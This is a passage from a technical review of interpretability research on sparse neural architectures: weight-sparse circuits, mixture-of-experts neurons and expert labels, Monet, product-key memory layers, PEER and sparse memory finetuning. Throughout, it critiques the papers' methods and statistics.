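*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 components for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Since the search can find a circuit for something the model doesn't do, the circuits it finds for the model's real behaviours may also be wrong.

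This happened in a task where the model had to match "him" or "her" to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. The complete model was right on 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Many of the circuits used the second name and almost always failed on the same-gender sentences.

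Normalisation is part of the problem. Removing most components shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then enlarges what remains, so a few weak contributions can look sufficient. When Drori held the normalisation at its original scale, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so this isn't a complete solution. Drori attributes the problem to the search method and doesn't conclude that sparse weights are a bad idea.

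The Sparse Transformer's circuits could have the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues also chose components for their effect on the prediction, and their model also normalises the residual stream. Setting neurons to zero is less of a concern than in a dense model, because a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand has an average activation close to zero. But each circuit comes from a single prompt, so its faithfulness score doesn't measure whether the circuit would give the right answer if the prompt said Jack was thirsty.

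## Neurons and experts in mixture-of-experts models

Unlike the Sparse Transformer, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer does not have to match the input against every key, because a router picks a few experts before the layer computes any activations. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures all used MoE layers when it was written. If skipping most neurons makes the rest easier to interpret, many of the strongest models already have this advantage.

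### Routing and the equivalent wide layer

A router is a matrix R with one column per expert. It gives each expert a score, keeps the k highest scores, and in the common form applies a softmax to turn them into gate weights. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs:

$$s = xR, \qquad g = \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{TopK}(s)), \qquad y = \sum_j g_j E_j(x)$$

If four experts score 2, 1.2, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 0.69 and 0.31, and the other two don't run. Training usually includes a penalty for using the experts unevenly, because otherwise the router may leave most of them unused.

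Write $a_{ji}$ for the activation of neuron i in expert j, and $v_{ji}$ for its value. Then

$$y = \sum_j g_j \sum_i a_{ji} v_{ji} = \sum_{j,i} (g_j a_{ji})\, v_{ji}$$

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer computes the same output as an ordinary feed-forward layer that contains every expert's neurons, with each activation multiplied by its expert's gate weight, which is zero for experts that aren't selected. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to treat an MoE layer as one wide, sparse feed-forward layer. Each layer of OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons and runs eight of them per token. The equivalent wide layer has 65,536 neurons, of which 57,344 are exactly zero on any one token. The experts use SwiGLU, whose activations are rarely exactly zero, so the output is still a sum of about 8,192 weighted value vectors.

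The gate weight affects which texts count as a neuron's strongest examples. A neuron with an activation of 4 in an expert with a gate weight of 0.1 adds 0.4 times its value vector to the output, less than a neuron with an activation of 1 in an expert with a gate weight of 0.6. When the router doesn't pick an expert, all of that expert's neurons are zero. A neuron whose key matches "Paris" is therefore inactive on a text about Paris if the router picks other experts, so several experts may each need a Paris neuron.

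### Superposition in toy experts

Elhage and colleagues had argued that superposition is less useful in a layer that computes only its active neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this on small models that compress 100 features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense model had 20 hidden dimensions. The MoE models divided the same total among 4, 10 or 20 experts and ran one, two or five of these per input. The dense model represented the most features per dimension, and models with more experts represented fewer.

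The dense model also had the lowest reconstruction loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. So part of the reduction in superposition came from the mixture-of-experts models representing less of the input. The share of experts that ran stayed between 20% and 25%, so this comparison tests the effect of dividing a model into more and smaller experts, not the effect of sparser routing. In other experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues kept one expert active and increased the total number of experts. Superposition again fell, but each added expert also gave the model more parameters.

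Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition", which is weaker than the usual meaning. Their models apply no nonlinearity to the hidden vectors, so in experts with more than one dimension nothing makes a feature align with a single coordinate. Even in this weaker sense, 461 of the 1,000 experts in 100 ten-expert models with a standard initialisation had no monosemantic feature.

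### Probing neurons in real models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 published language models, six dense and six MoE. They used k-sparse probing with 1 to 64 neurons on 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, LaTeX, code and simple properties of text, such as whether it contains a digit. Most of these concepts concern the form of a text more than its meaning.

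For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. In a dense model, they trained a probe on every layer and reported the best layer's F1 score. In an MoE model, they trained a probe on every expert in every layer, using only the tokens routed to that expert, and reported the best expert's score.

The experts scored higher than dense layers in almost every comparison. The gap was largest with one neuron, where experts often scored close to their maximum and dense layers scored poorly. Models with sparser routing scored higher still. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts, scored noticeably higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

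Herbst and colleagues' best control compares OLMoE-1B-7B with two related dense models. OLMo-1B has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, which matches the number of layers and active neurons in OLMoE. OLMo-7B has about as many total parameters as OLMoE but uses roughly seven times as many per token. OLMoE still did better than OLMo-7B, so its total size doesn't explain its advantage. But they used existing models, which may also differ in training data and length of training.

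### The best of a thousand experts

Herbst and colleagues also had far more probes to choose from in the MoE models. The table shows how many blocks (experts or dense layers) they probed in five of the models. The last column assumes that each expert receives an average share of the 5,000 tokens, a quarter of which the researchers set aside for testing.

| Model | Blocks probed | Neurons in total | Test tokens per block |
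|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 131,072 | 1,250 |
| OLMo-7B | 32 | 352,256 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 3,670,016 | about 310 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 4,718,592 | about 80 |

OLMoE has three times as many candidate neurons as OLMo-7B and 32 times as many blocks. Each block's score is also based on about an eighth as many test tokens, so it is noisier. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overestimates the best block's performance. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the best block, so Herbst and colleagues presumably chose it by the same score they report.

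Suppose every probe in every model had a true accuracy of 0.80 and the errors were independent. The best block would then appear to have an accuracy of about 0.82 in OLMo-7B, 0.86 in Mixtral, 0.90 in OLMoE and 0.95 in Qwen3. The models would fall in the same order as in the reported trend, even with no difference in their neurons. This inflation shrinks as true accuracy approaches 1, so it would also be largest for single-neuron probes, where dense layers do worst. Real probes differ in quality, so the calculation doesn't show that the advantage of experts is an illusion, but we can't tell from the reported curves how much of it is real.

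Filtering the tokens by expert can also inflate F1 scores. Suppose an expert receives 600 of the 5,000 tokens, and 540 of them are in LaTeX. A probe that labels every token "LaTeX" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. On the original balanced set, the same probe scores 0.67. The paper does not describe rebalancing the tokens after filtering, so the best-scoring expert for a concept could be one that receives mostly tokens of that concept.

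Herbst and colleagues reasonably use the filter to find out what a neuron distinguishes among the tokens it processes. In the equivalent wide layer, however, the same neuron has an activation of zero on every token routed to other experts. The expert in the example receives only 540 of the 2,500 LaTeX tokens, so even a perfect LaTeX neuron inside it would have a recall of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.36 over all the tokens. Someone looking for where the model represents LaTeX would have to find similar neurons in other experts too.

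Several controls would show how much routing contributes: choosing the best block on separate tokens, restoring the class balance within each expert, and drawing 32 experts at random from OLMoE to compare with the 32 layers of OLMo-7B. Another control could be to probe untrained MoE models, since random layers scored nearly as well as trained ones when Ye, Suzuki and colleagues ran the SAEBench probing test.

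### MoE-X: making the experts sparse inside

Yang and colleagues trained their own models, which allows closer comparisons. They used records of chess games because the moves determine the position of every piece, so the correct answer is known. The models had eight layers and read the games one character at a time.

*Coverage* measures how well single neurons in a layer detect 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3". It is the average, over these facts, of the best F1 score that any neuron reaches at any threshold tested. *Reconstruction* measures how well one can rebuild the whole board using only neurons that detect some fact with a precision of at least 0.95.

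Wider layers had higher coverage. A model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 features trained on a narrower model. Some of this gain may again come from choosing among more candidates. Making activations sparser with ReLU or a top-K rule usually raised coverage too, especially in larger models, but the sparsest setting was not always the best, and Yang and colleagues found no rule for choosing the right level of sparsity.

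MoE-X changes the usual mixture-of-experts (MoE) design in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, so many activations inside a chosen expert are exactly zero. Its router estimates which experts will have the fewest active neurons and selects those.

Counting the active neurons directly would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number. It treats the keys in an expert as draws from a normal distribution. The matches between those keys and an input x then also follow a normal distribution, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ the router can calculate cheaply from averages over the keys. With D neurons in the expert, the expected number of positive matches is

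$$D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Take two experts with 2,048 neurons. If μ/σ is −1 in one, about 325 of its neurons should be active, and if μ/σ is −0.5 in the other, about 630 should be. The router prefers the expert with 325. Its scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the real number of active neurons. Because the scores depend on the experts' own keys, training can also change the keys to make the experts sparser.

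The chess models in the next table include a Switch Transformer, which is a standard MoE design. The Switch Transformer and MoE-X each run two of eight experts. All the models in the table use a similar number of parameters per token.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.424 | 0.734 |
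| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from a trained dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X has the highest scores, and its loss is about the same as the dense model's (0.211 against 0.213), so it hasn't learned less. But the best version of MoE-X started from a trained dense model, so it had extra training. The fairest comparison is with the dense model trained for longer, which reduces MoE-X's lead in reconstruction from 0.232 to 0.166. The version of MoE-X trained from scratch does slightly worse on reconstruction than that longer-trained model. Yang and colleagues argue that its experts had too little training, since each sees only a quarter of the tokens on average.

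The MoE layers also have 16,384 neurons, compared with 4,096 in the dense layer, which again gives them an advantage in the search for the best neuron. In the width experiment, a dense layer with 8,192 neurons had a reported coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X or any other model in this table, although the training set-ups may differ.

An ablation helps separate the effects of routing and activation sparsity. With ordinary experts and an ordinary router, reconstruction was 0.734. Changing only the experts to ReLU raised it to 0.829, changing only the router raised it to 0.740, and changing both raised it to 0.840. Coverage hardly changed. Most of the improvement over a standard MoE model therefore came from limiting activity inside the experts, which reduced the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 313, or to 166 with the new router. ReLU doesn't always help, since it lowered both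 scores in the dense chess model.

Yang and colleagues trained small and medium models on web pages. MoE-X predicted text better than dense GPT-2 models but used more parameters per token. On one test set, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, against 22.83 for the small GPT-2. Standard Switch Transformers predicted text about as well as MoE-X. In an AutoInterp detection test on 1,000 random neurons, the small MoE-X roughly matched SAE features from the small GPT-2. The medium MoE-X did better, but that comparison is less useful because the SAE was trained on a smaller model. The test sampled texts from every tenth of a neuron's activation range, which avoids the main weakness of using only the top-activating examples.

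### Labels for whole experts

If describing every neuron is impractical, a person might describe each expert as a whole. Herbst and colleagues tried this on about 1,100 experts from OLMoE, Qwen3 and ERNIE-4.5. They measured how much an expert contributed at each token by the length of its output multiplied by its gate weight:

$$g_j \,\|E_j(x)\|_2$$

For each expert, a language model read 20 of the 40 text snippets with the highest peak activations, along with the tokens the expert promoted, and wrote a one-sentence label. The same model, in a separate role, then used the label to tell ten of the remaining snippets from ten that had strongly activated other experts. The F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts and often above 0.9 for those in Qwen3.

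One label, "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers", scored a perfect 1.0. Some failures came from the labelling rather than the experts. An expert that promoted ordinary verbs after words like "can" got a label about verbs of "achievement and overcoming", because a few vivid examples contained such verbs. The label matched one of the ten active snippets and scored 0.18.

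These scores cover only an expert's 40 strongest activations. The researchers processed two million tokens, and an average OLMoE expert ran on 250,000 of them, so the 40 are about one in 6,000. As with SoLU neurons, a clear pattern in the strongest activations may not hold for the rest.

Herbst and colleagues labelled one OLMoE expert as predicting the mechanics of role-playing games, but this label can't describe most of what the expert does. An average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight, and role-playing games make up far less of ordinary text than that. The researchers' measurements show that this expert receives a mix of tokens close to the average for its layer, mostly common words such as "and" and "of". The label may still be right about the expert's largest contributions. The researchers didn't label comparable blocks of neurons from a dense layer, so we don't know whether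 grouping neurons by expert made the labels better.

Researchers tested whether the labels for OLMoE experts predict what the experts do on new text. For each of 30 experts, they wrote 20 prompts with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked the 64 experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target's score. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. It did not run on 80% of the prompts written for other experts.

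The top-eight result is weaker evidence than it seems, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score is automatically in the top eight. The 80% is also unremarkable, since an average expert doesn't run on 87.5% of tokens. The informative finding is that the labelled experts ran consistently on their own prompts, far more often than chance would predict. This supports the labels as descriptions of when an expert runs. However, nobody removed an expert to see whether the prediction changed, and the measure ignores what later layers do with the expert's output.

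### Tasks, features and paths

Herbst and colleagues conclude from the labels that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets, rather than cover broad domains, such as biology. They also grouped the vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far the tokens that an expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters. This is weak evidence for tasks over domains, because a finer grouping tends to increase the difference whatever the experts do. Merging two clusters can hide a difference but can't create one. For example, if an expert promotes "bee" while its layer promotes "bee" and "wasp" equally, the difference vanishes when both words fall in a cluster of insects.

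Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, avoided choosing categories in advance. They trained SAEs with about a million features on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since the layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, the activation of an active feature splits exactly into one part per expert plus a constant:

$$z_f = \sum_j g_j\,(E_j(x) \cdot k_f) + b_f$$

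where $k_f$ is the feature's key. In layer 30 the largest expert contribution to a feature averaged 51% of the positive total, although the largest gate weight averaged only 23%. For 62% of the features, exactly one expert supplied at least a fifth of the activation on average. Expert 50 mostly served features about Java and Android, and expert 57 features about web pages.

This fits the idea that experts have fairly fine-grained specializations. Based on the published shares, an average expert in layer 30 is a main contributor to about 9,000 features. Those features may share a theme, but the expert covers more than a single concept. Zhuo and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained MoE layer, so it's unclear how much of the concentration comes from training.

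Ye, Yuan and Sharkey are more pessimistic about single experts, which they regard as polysemantic. They propose interpreting *paths* instead, where a path is the sequence of highest-scoring experts that a token passes through. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, they recorded paths through nine middle layers for about 10 million tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with the same path often had related meanings. For example, "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat) shared a path.

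We expect a path to be more specific than an expert, since nine choices among 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths. This resembles the toy model in which pairs of neurons identified features that no single neuron did. A path can therefore be monosemantic without making any one layer easier to interpret. A path also includes only the highest-scoring expert in each layer it covers, while gpt-oss-20b runs four per token.

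The router is linear, so it responds only to the part of x that lies along its weight vectors, which span at most 32 directions in this model. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey split each x into this visible part and the remainder, and clustered tokens by each. At least 95% of the clusters in both cases passed an automatic test of interpretability, but for different reasons. Clusters based on the remainder mostly collected repetitions of one token. Ten tokens from one of these clusters included 1.1 distinct tokens on average, compared with 4.3 for clusters based on the visible part. Routing in the middle layers apparently depends more on a token's function than on its identity.

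The two accounts of experts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because they describe different sets of tokens. Herbst and colleagues describe the rare tokens on which an expert contributes most, while Ye, Yuan and Sharkey describe all the tokens for which it ranks first. An expert can therefore have a recognisable speciality even if most of the tokens it processes fall outside it.

### Monet: 262,144 experts per layer

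If experts are polysemantic because there are too few of them, adding more should make them less polysemantic. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports some evidence for this in image models, where experts became steadily less polysemantic as their number rose from 32 to 1,024. The paper judged this by whether removing an expert hurt accuracy on only one class of image. However, the average excluded experts whose removal had no effect.

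Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, extended the idea to 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so they built each one from two parts. In the "horizontal" version, a layer stores 512 bottom halves, which contain keys, and 512 top halves, which contain values. Any bottom half can combine with any top half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The layer needs 1/512 of the parameters that separate experts would require. A "vertical" version splits each expert's neurons and outputs into left and right halves.

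The router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the weights. For one set of router scores, and without bias terms, the horizontal layer computes

$$\sum_{i,j} g_i\, g'_j\, V_j f(U_i x) = \Big(\sum_j g'_j V_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_i f(U_i x)\Big)$$

where $U_i$ is a bottom half and $V_j$ a top half. The right-hand side is much cheaper to compute, but it also shows that the experts are not independent. If a token needs the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), the layer must also run (1, 2) and (2, 1). Monet uses several sets of router scores at once, which loosens this constraint without removing it.

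Monet performs slightly worse than dense models of similar total size. At about four billion parameters, the dense model averaged 0.520 on eight benchmarks without examples in the prompt, compared with 0.511 for the vertical version of Monet and 0.503 for the horizontal version. Performance dropped much more when Park and colleagues inserted SAEs into a finished model, Gemma 2 2B. Replacing its feed-forward outputs with SAE reconstructions lowered its average from 0.571 to 0.473.

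The Monet paper also reports that switching off the relevant experts can remove knowledge of a subject or a programming language, or reduce toxic output, without degrading general performance. This is a practical use that labels alone don't offer. It also tests experts by intervention, but it tests them as a group, and a group can contain most of the model's knowledge of biology even if many of its members also respond to something else. Because each expert is a pair of halves shared with other experts, switching off one expert leaves both of its halves in use elsewhere.

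The published examples of single experts are mixed. Park and colleagues label one expert "Chemical Compounds". Its strongest tokens include letters from HClO and SO2, but also the "F" in "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", from a text about red algae and nutritional value. The expert may respond more generally to letters followed by small numbers, which appear most often in chemical formulas.

Both versions of Monet scored below the ordinary dense model on Yang and colleagues' chess test, with coverage of 0.312 and 0.283 against 0.356. Yang and colleagues suspect that the experts cannot function independently because they share halves. However, the test scored neurons scaled by the gate weights, while Park and colleagues claim that the experts are monosemantic. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence against monosemanticity in Monet's neurons than in its experts.

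## Memory layers with product keys

Monet builds experts by combining halves, so it can store many experts. Memory layers use a related trick to search many slots. With a million slots, matching the input against every key, as the Sparse Transformer does, would take far too much computation. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) showed how to find the best slots out of a million while scoring only about two thousand half-keys.

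### The lookup, step by step

Each key is two half-keys joined end to end. The layer stores two lists of half-keys, and any half-key from the first list can join any from the second, so two lists of 1,000 give one million keys. The layer stores a separate, complete value for each key.

For each token, the layer turns the token's vector into a query and splits the query in half. It takes the dot product of the first half with every half-key in the first list, and of the second half with every half-key in the second. Suppose that each list has three half-keys, with scores of (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1.5, −1), and that K = 2. The layer keeps the two best from each list. These form four candidate slots, and a slot's score is the sum of its two half-scores:

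| | Second half: 2 | Second half: 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First half: 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| First half: 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

The layer selects the slots that score 5 and 4.5. A softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.62 and 0.38, and the output is the weighted sum of the two values. The layer never scores the other five slots.

This shortcut always finds the true top K. If a slot's first half-key is not among the K best in its list, replacing it with any of those K gives a slot with a higher score, so at least K slots score higher than the original. The same argument applies to the second half-key.

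With 1,000 half-keys per list and K = 32, the layer makes 2,000 comparisons between half-length vectors and adds the two scores in each of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, instead of comparing the query with a million full keys. Lample and colleagues usually run four of these lookups, called heads, on every token and add up their outputs, so the layer reads up to 128 values per token.

### Slots that share a half-key

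Slots with a half-key in common are not independent. In the example, both selected slots use the half-key that scored 3. More generally, if $s_{ij}$ is the score of the slot that joins half-key i from the first list to half-key j from the second, then

$$s_{11} + s_{22} = s_{12} + s_{21}$$

because both sides add up the same four half-scores. At least one of the slots on the right must therefore score as high as the weaker slot on the left. A head with K = 2 can't read just slots (1, 1) and (2, 2), except in a tie, even if those are the two that would help most. Monet's experts have a similar constraint, and several heads loosen it here too.

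Sharing half-keys between slots helps with training. Lample and colleagues compared two models with about 147,000 memory slots each. The model with product keys used 99.6% of its slots on test text, while the model with a separate key for each slot used 10.1% and had a higher perplexity (22.1 against 20.7). This is probably because a half-key gets a training signal whenever the model reads any of its slots, which leaves few slots with keys that never match anything.

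### What memory adds to a model

Lample and colleagues trained their models on 28 billion words of news. A 12-layer model with one memory layer reached a perplexity of 15.6, slightly better than the 16.0 of a 24-layer model without memory, and ran almost twice as fast.

Berges and colleagues scaled this up to 64 million slots, which hold 128 billion parameters. They also let three layers share one pool of slots and added a gate to the output. The table compares models built on the same 1.3-billion-parameter base and includes Llama 2 7B for reference. The scores are the percentage of exact matches on Natural Questions and F1 on TriviaQA, two tests of factual knowledge.

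| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Memory, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory, 64 million slots | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B (dense) | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

Llama 2 7B used ten times as much computation in training as the memory model, so extra slots can replace a good deal of computation when a task depends on stored facts. But adding memory layers helped only up to about three, and with six the loss rose back to the level of a model with one. A memory model therefore keeps ordinary feed-forward layers in most of its blocks, and looking at the slots doesn't explain what those layers do.

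The gate also makes a slot harder to describe. If y is the weighted sum of the selected values, the layer outputs

$$(y \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_1))\,W_2$$

The gated output still splits exactly into one contribution per slot, but each contribution now depends on the input as well as the value. For example, a gate of (2, −0.2) turns a value of (1, 1) into (2, −0.2), while a gate of (−0.2, 2) on another token turns it into (−0.2, 2). Projecting a value onto the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues did with ordinary neurons, would therefore no longer give one ranking for the slot. Sharing the pool adds to the problem because the same slot can contribute to the residual stream at three depths.

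### PEER: slots that compute

He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, kept the product-key lookup but replaced each stored value with an expert that has a single neuron. The design is called PEER, for parameter efficient expert retrieval. For the set I of experts that a head selects, it computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in I} g_i\, f(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the weight from the lookup, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the neuron's input and output weights. In He's main models, eight heads each select 16 of about a million neurons, so each token gets a feed-forward layer of up to 128 neurons chosen for it. This comes close to the idealised layer of Elhage and colleagues, which computes only the neurons it uses.

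Each neuron has a product key, which determines whether the layer selects it, and a second key $u_i$, which determines how strongly it activates. A description of the neuron has to account for both. If the product key responds to French text and $u_i$ responds to negation, the neuron adds to the output mainly on negations in French, even though the layer also selects it on plenty of other French text.

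At the larger of two training budgets, PEER reached a perplexity of 16.45 on web text, compared with 17.36 for a product-key memory, 17.12 for a mixture-of-experts model and 18.31 for a dense model. Berges and colleagues found that PEER did about as well as their basic memory layer with the same number of parameters, and slightly worse than their improved one. Neither paper tested whether people can interpret the individual slots or neurons.

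### Logging the reads

The impression that memory layers are easy to inspect combines three claims: that a person can log which slots the model reads, that each slot has one meaning, and that changing a slot has a local effect. Any one of them could be true without the others.

The claim about logging is true by design, because the lookup produces a short list of slots with their weights, and all other slots contribute exactly zero. Unlike with SwiGLU neurons, researchers don't need to choose a cutoff for when a slot counts as active.

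Lample and colleagues used such logs to measure how a model spreads its reads over the slots. They added up the weights that each slot received on the test text and divided by the total, which gives each slot a share $z_i$. They then measured how far the shares of N slots are from equal:

$$KL = \log N + \sum_i z_i \log z_i$$

The KL divergence is zero if every slot has the same share of use. With natural logarithms, it would have the same value if $N e^{-KL}$ of the $N$ slots were used equally and the rest were unused.

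| Slots | Queries normalised | Slots used | KL | Equivalent number of slots | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | yes | 100% | 0.56 | about 9,400 | 23.0 |
| 1,048,576 | no | 25.8% | 2.06 | about 134,000 | 19.8 |
| 1,048,576 | yes | 80.3% | 0.95 | about 406,000 | 18.0 |

The best model didn't use about a fifth of its slots on the test text, and some of the others were used much more than average. The largest model in He's paper used nearly every neuron, and the unevenness of use was similar, at 1.06.

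These statistics help find wasted capacity, but they don't measure whether the slots are meaningful. A layer that picked its slots at random would use almost all of them and have a KL near zero.

### Whether a slot has one meaning

A slot's address is a pair of numbers that, unlike an address in a memory indexed by the input token, doesn't indicate what the slot represents. Researchers have to infer that from the texts for which the model selects the slot. In the design of Lample and colleagues, a slot may represent several unrelated things, because each head has its own two lists of half-keys but all heads share the same values. Each slot therefore has four different keys, one per head, and nothing requires them to match related texts. PEER avoids this problem by sharing one set of keys across its heads.

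Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, looked at which slots a model reads when it processes a fact. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model had one memory layer with a million slots. For each fact, they gave the model several paraphrases and a question about it, and found the slots it read every time. This "core set" usually contained 100 to 500 slots. For the fact that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna, it contained 169.

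Some of these slots may have little to do with the cat. The core set would also include any slot that the model reads on almost every English sentence, and Lin and colleagues suspect that some slots serve general purposes such as syntax. Subtracting the slots that the model also reads on unrelated questions would have given a better estimate. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the model keeps each fact in its own slot. The model looks more like the toy models in which a combination of neurons identifies a feature.

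Reads depend on meaning to some extent. *MoME* (2026) describes a memory whose lookup depends on context. In its examples, the model reads the same slot for prompts that use a word in the same sense, and a different slot for a prompt that uses it in another sense. The examples come from a single head in one layer, and they don't show whether a slot is specific to one sense. The slot read for the financial sense of "bank" could also be read for many unrelated words.

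### Changing slots without damaging the rest

Changing a slot's value can directly affect only the tokens that read that slot. In Lin and colleagues' model, each token reads at most 128 of a million slots, so the average slot is read by at most about one token in 8,000. The change can also affect later tokens indirectly, because attention passes them information from the tokens that read the slot. Changing a half-key, however, alters the scores of 1,000 slots at once.

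Lin and colleagues used this property to teach a model new facts without making it forget old ones. They turned 1,000 trivia questions into statements and trained on one fact at a time, with a batch of 64 paraphrases for each. Only the values of 500 slots could change in each step. To choose these slots, they borrowed a formula from document search, called TF-IDF:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

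Here c(i) is the number of times the batch reads slot i, |B| is the number of batches in a reference sample of ordinary web text, and b(i) is the number of those batches that read slot i.

Suppose a batch makes 500,000 reads and the reference sample has 1,000 batches. If the batch reads a slot 2,000 times but all 1,000 reference batches also read it, the slot scores zero because log(1001/1001) = 0. If the batch reads another slot only 500 times but just nine reference batches read it, that slot scores 0.001 × 4.6 = 0.0046. The method therefore trains the second slot, which is specific to the new fact, and not the first.

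After this training, the memory model's F1 score on Natural Questions had dropped by 11%. Training all the weights of an ordinary model lowered the score by 89%, and LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, lowered it by 71%. The memory model learned the new facts at least as well as the others.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Lin and colleagues used the optimiser that worked best for each method. When they used AdamW for all three methods, the memory model still forgot less. With the memory model's simpler optimiser, the other two methods forgot less but also learned less.

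Training all the weights of the memory model caused much more forgetting than training only the top 500 slots, and training every slot that the batch read also caused more. Choosing slots by the number of reads alone, without the reference sample, did worse too. So the evidence for local effects applies to groups of slots picked because other text rarely uses them. These differences suggest that changing some of the other slots does affect unrelated text.

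The method also found much smaller sets of slots than the core sets. The question about the cat had a core set of 169 slots, but training 25 slots per step was enough for the model to answer it. For a fact about the golfer Walter Hagen, the core set had 193 slots, and training 100 per step was enough. A person could check 25 slots by hand, but these are slots where training can write a fact. The model may read many others when it recalls a fact from its original training.

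A replication on another model gave less favourable results. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added three memory layers of 16,384 slots each to the already trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, then finetuned it on medical exam questions. They chose which slots to update with a rule based on KL divergence that the same team introduced in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026).

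| Method | Medical exam | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory added to feed-forward layers | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory replacing feed-forward layers | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Training all weights | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Adding memory caused almost no forgetting, but the model learned about half as much as with LoRA. Its gain of 2.5 percentage points is no larger than the margin of error on a single score from 1,000 questions, and with the TF-IDF rule the gain was only 0.2 points. Little forgetting is expected when a model learns little, so these results are weak evidence that the changes have local effects. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of changing few slots from that of the earlier training that prepared the new layers.

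### Slots written while the model reads

The values in these models come from training on billions of tokens, and nobody can trace a value back to particular texts. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) introduces a layer whose values can be traced this way, because the model writes to the layer's slots while it reads a text. The layer has 262,144 slots and reads eight per token. After each chunk of text, it updates the values it read so that similar queries will retrieve the token that came next.

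For one token, let v be the vector to store, $\hat{v}$ the one that the layer retrieved, and $s_i$ the weight of slot i. If the layer's gate is fully open and no other token in the chunk read the same slots, the update is

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + s_i\,(v - \hat{v})$$

Retrieving again with the same weights closes a fraction $\sum_i s_i^2$ of the gap between $\hat{v}$ and v. With eight equal weights, this fraction is one eighth, and four readings of the same text would close about 41% of the gap. This may partly explain why rereading helped so much when Zhao and Jones hid codes in a long text and asked models for one of them. In many of the models without full attention, accuracy rose from under 10% after one reading to over 50% after two, and to over 70% with more.

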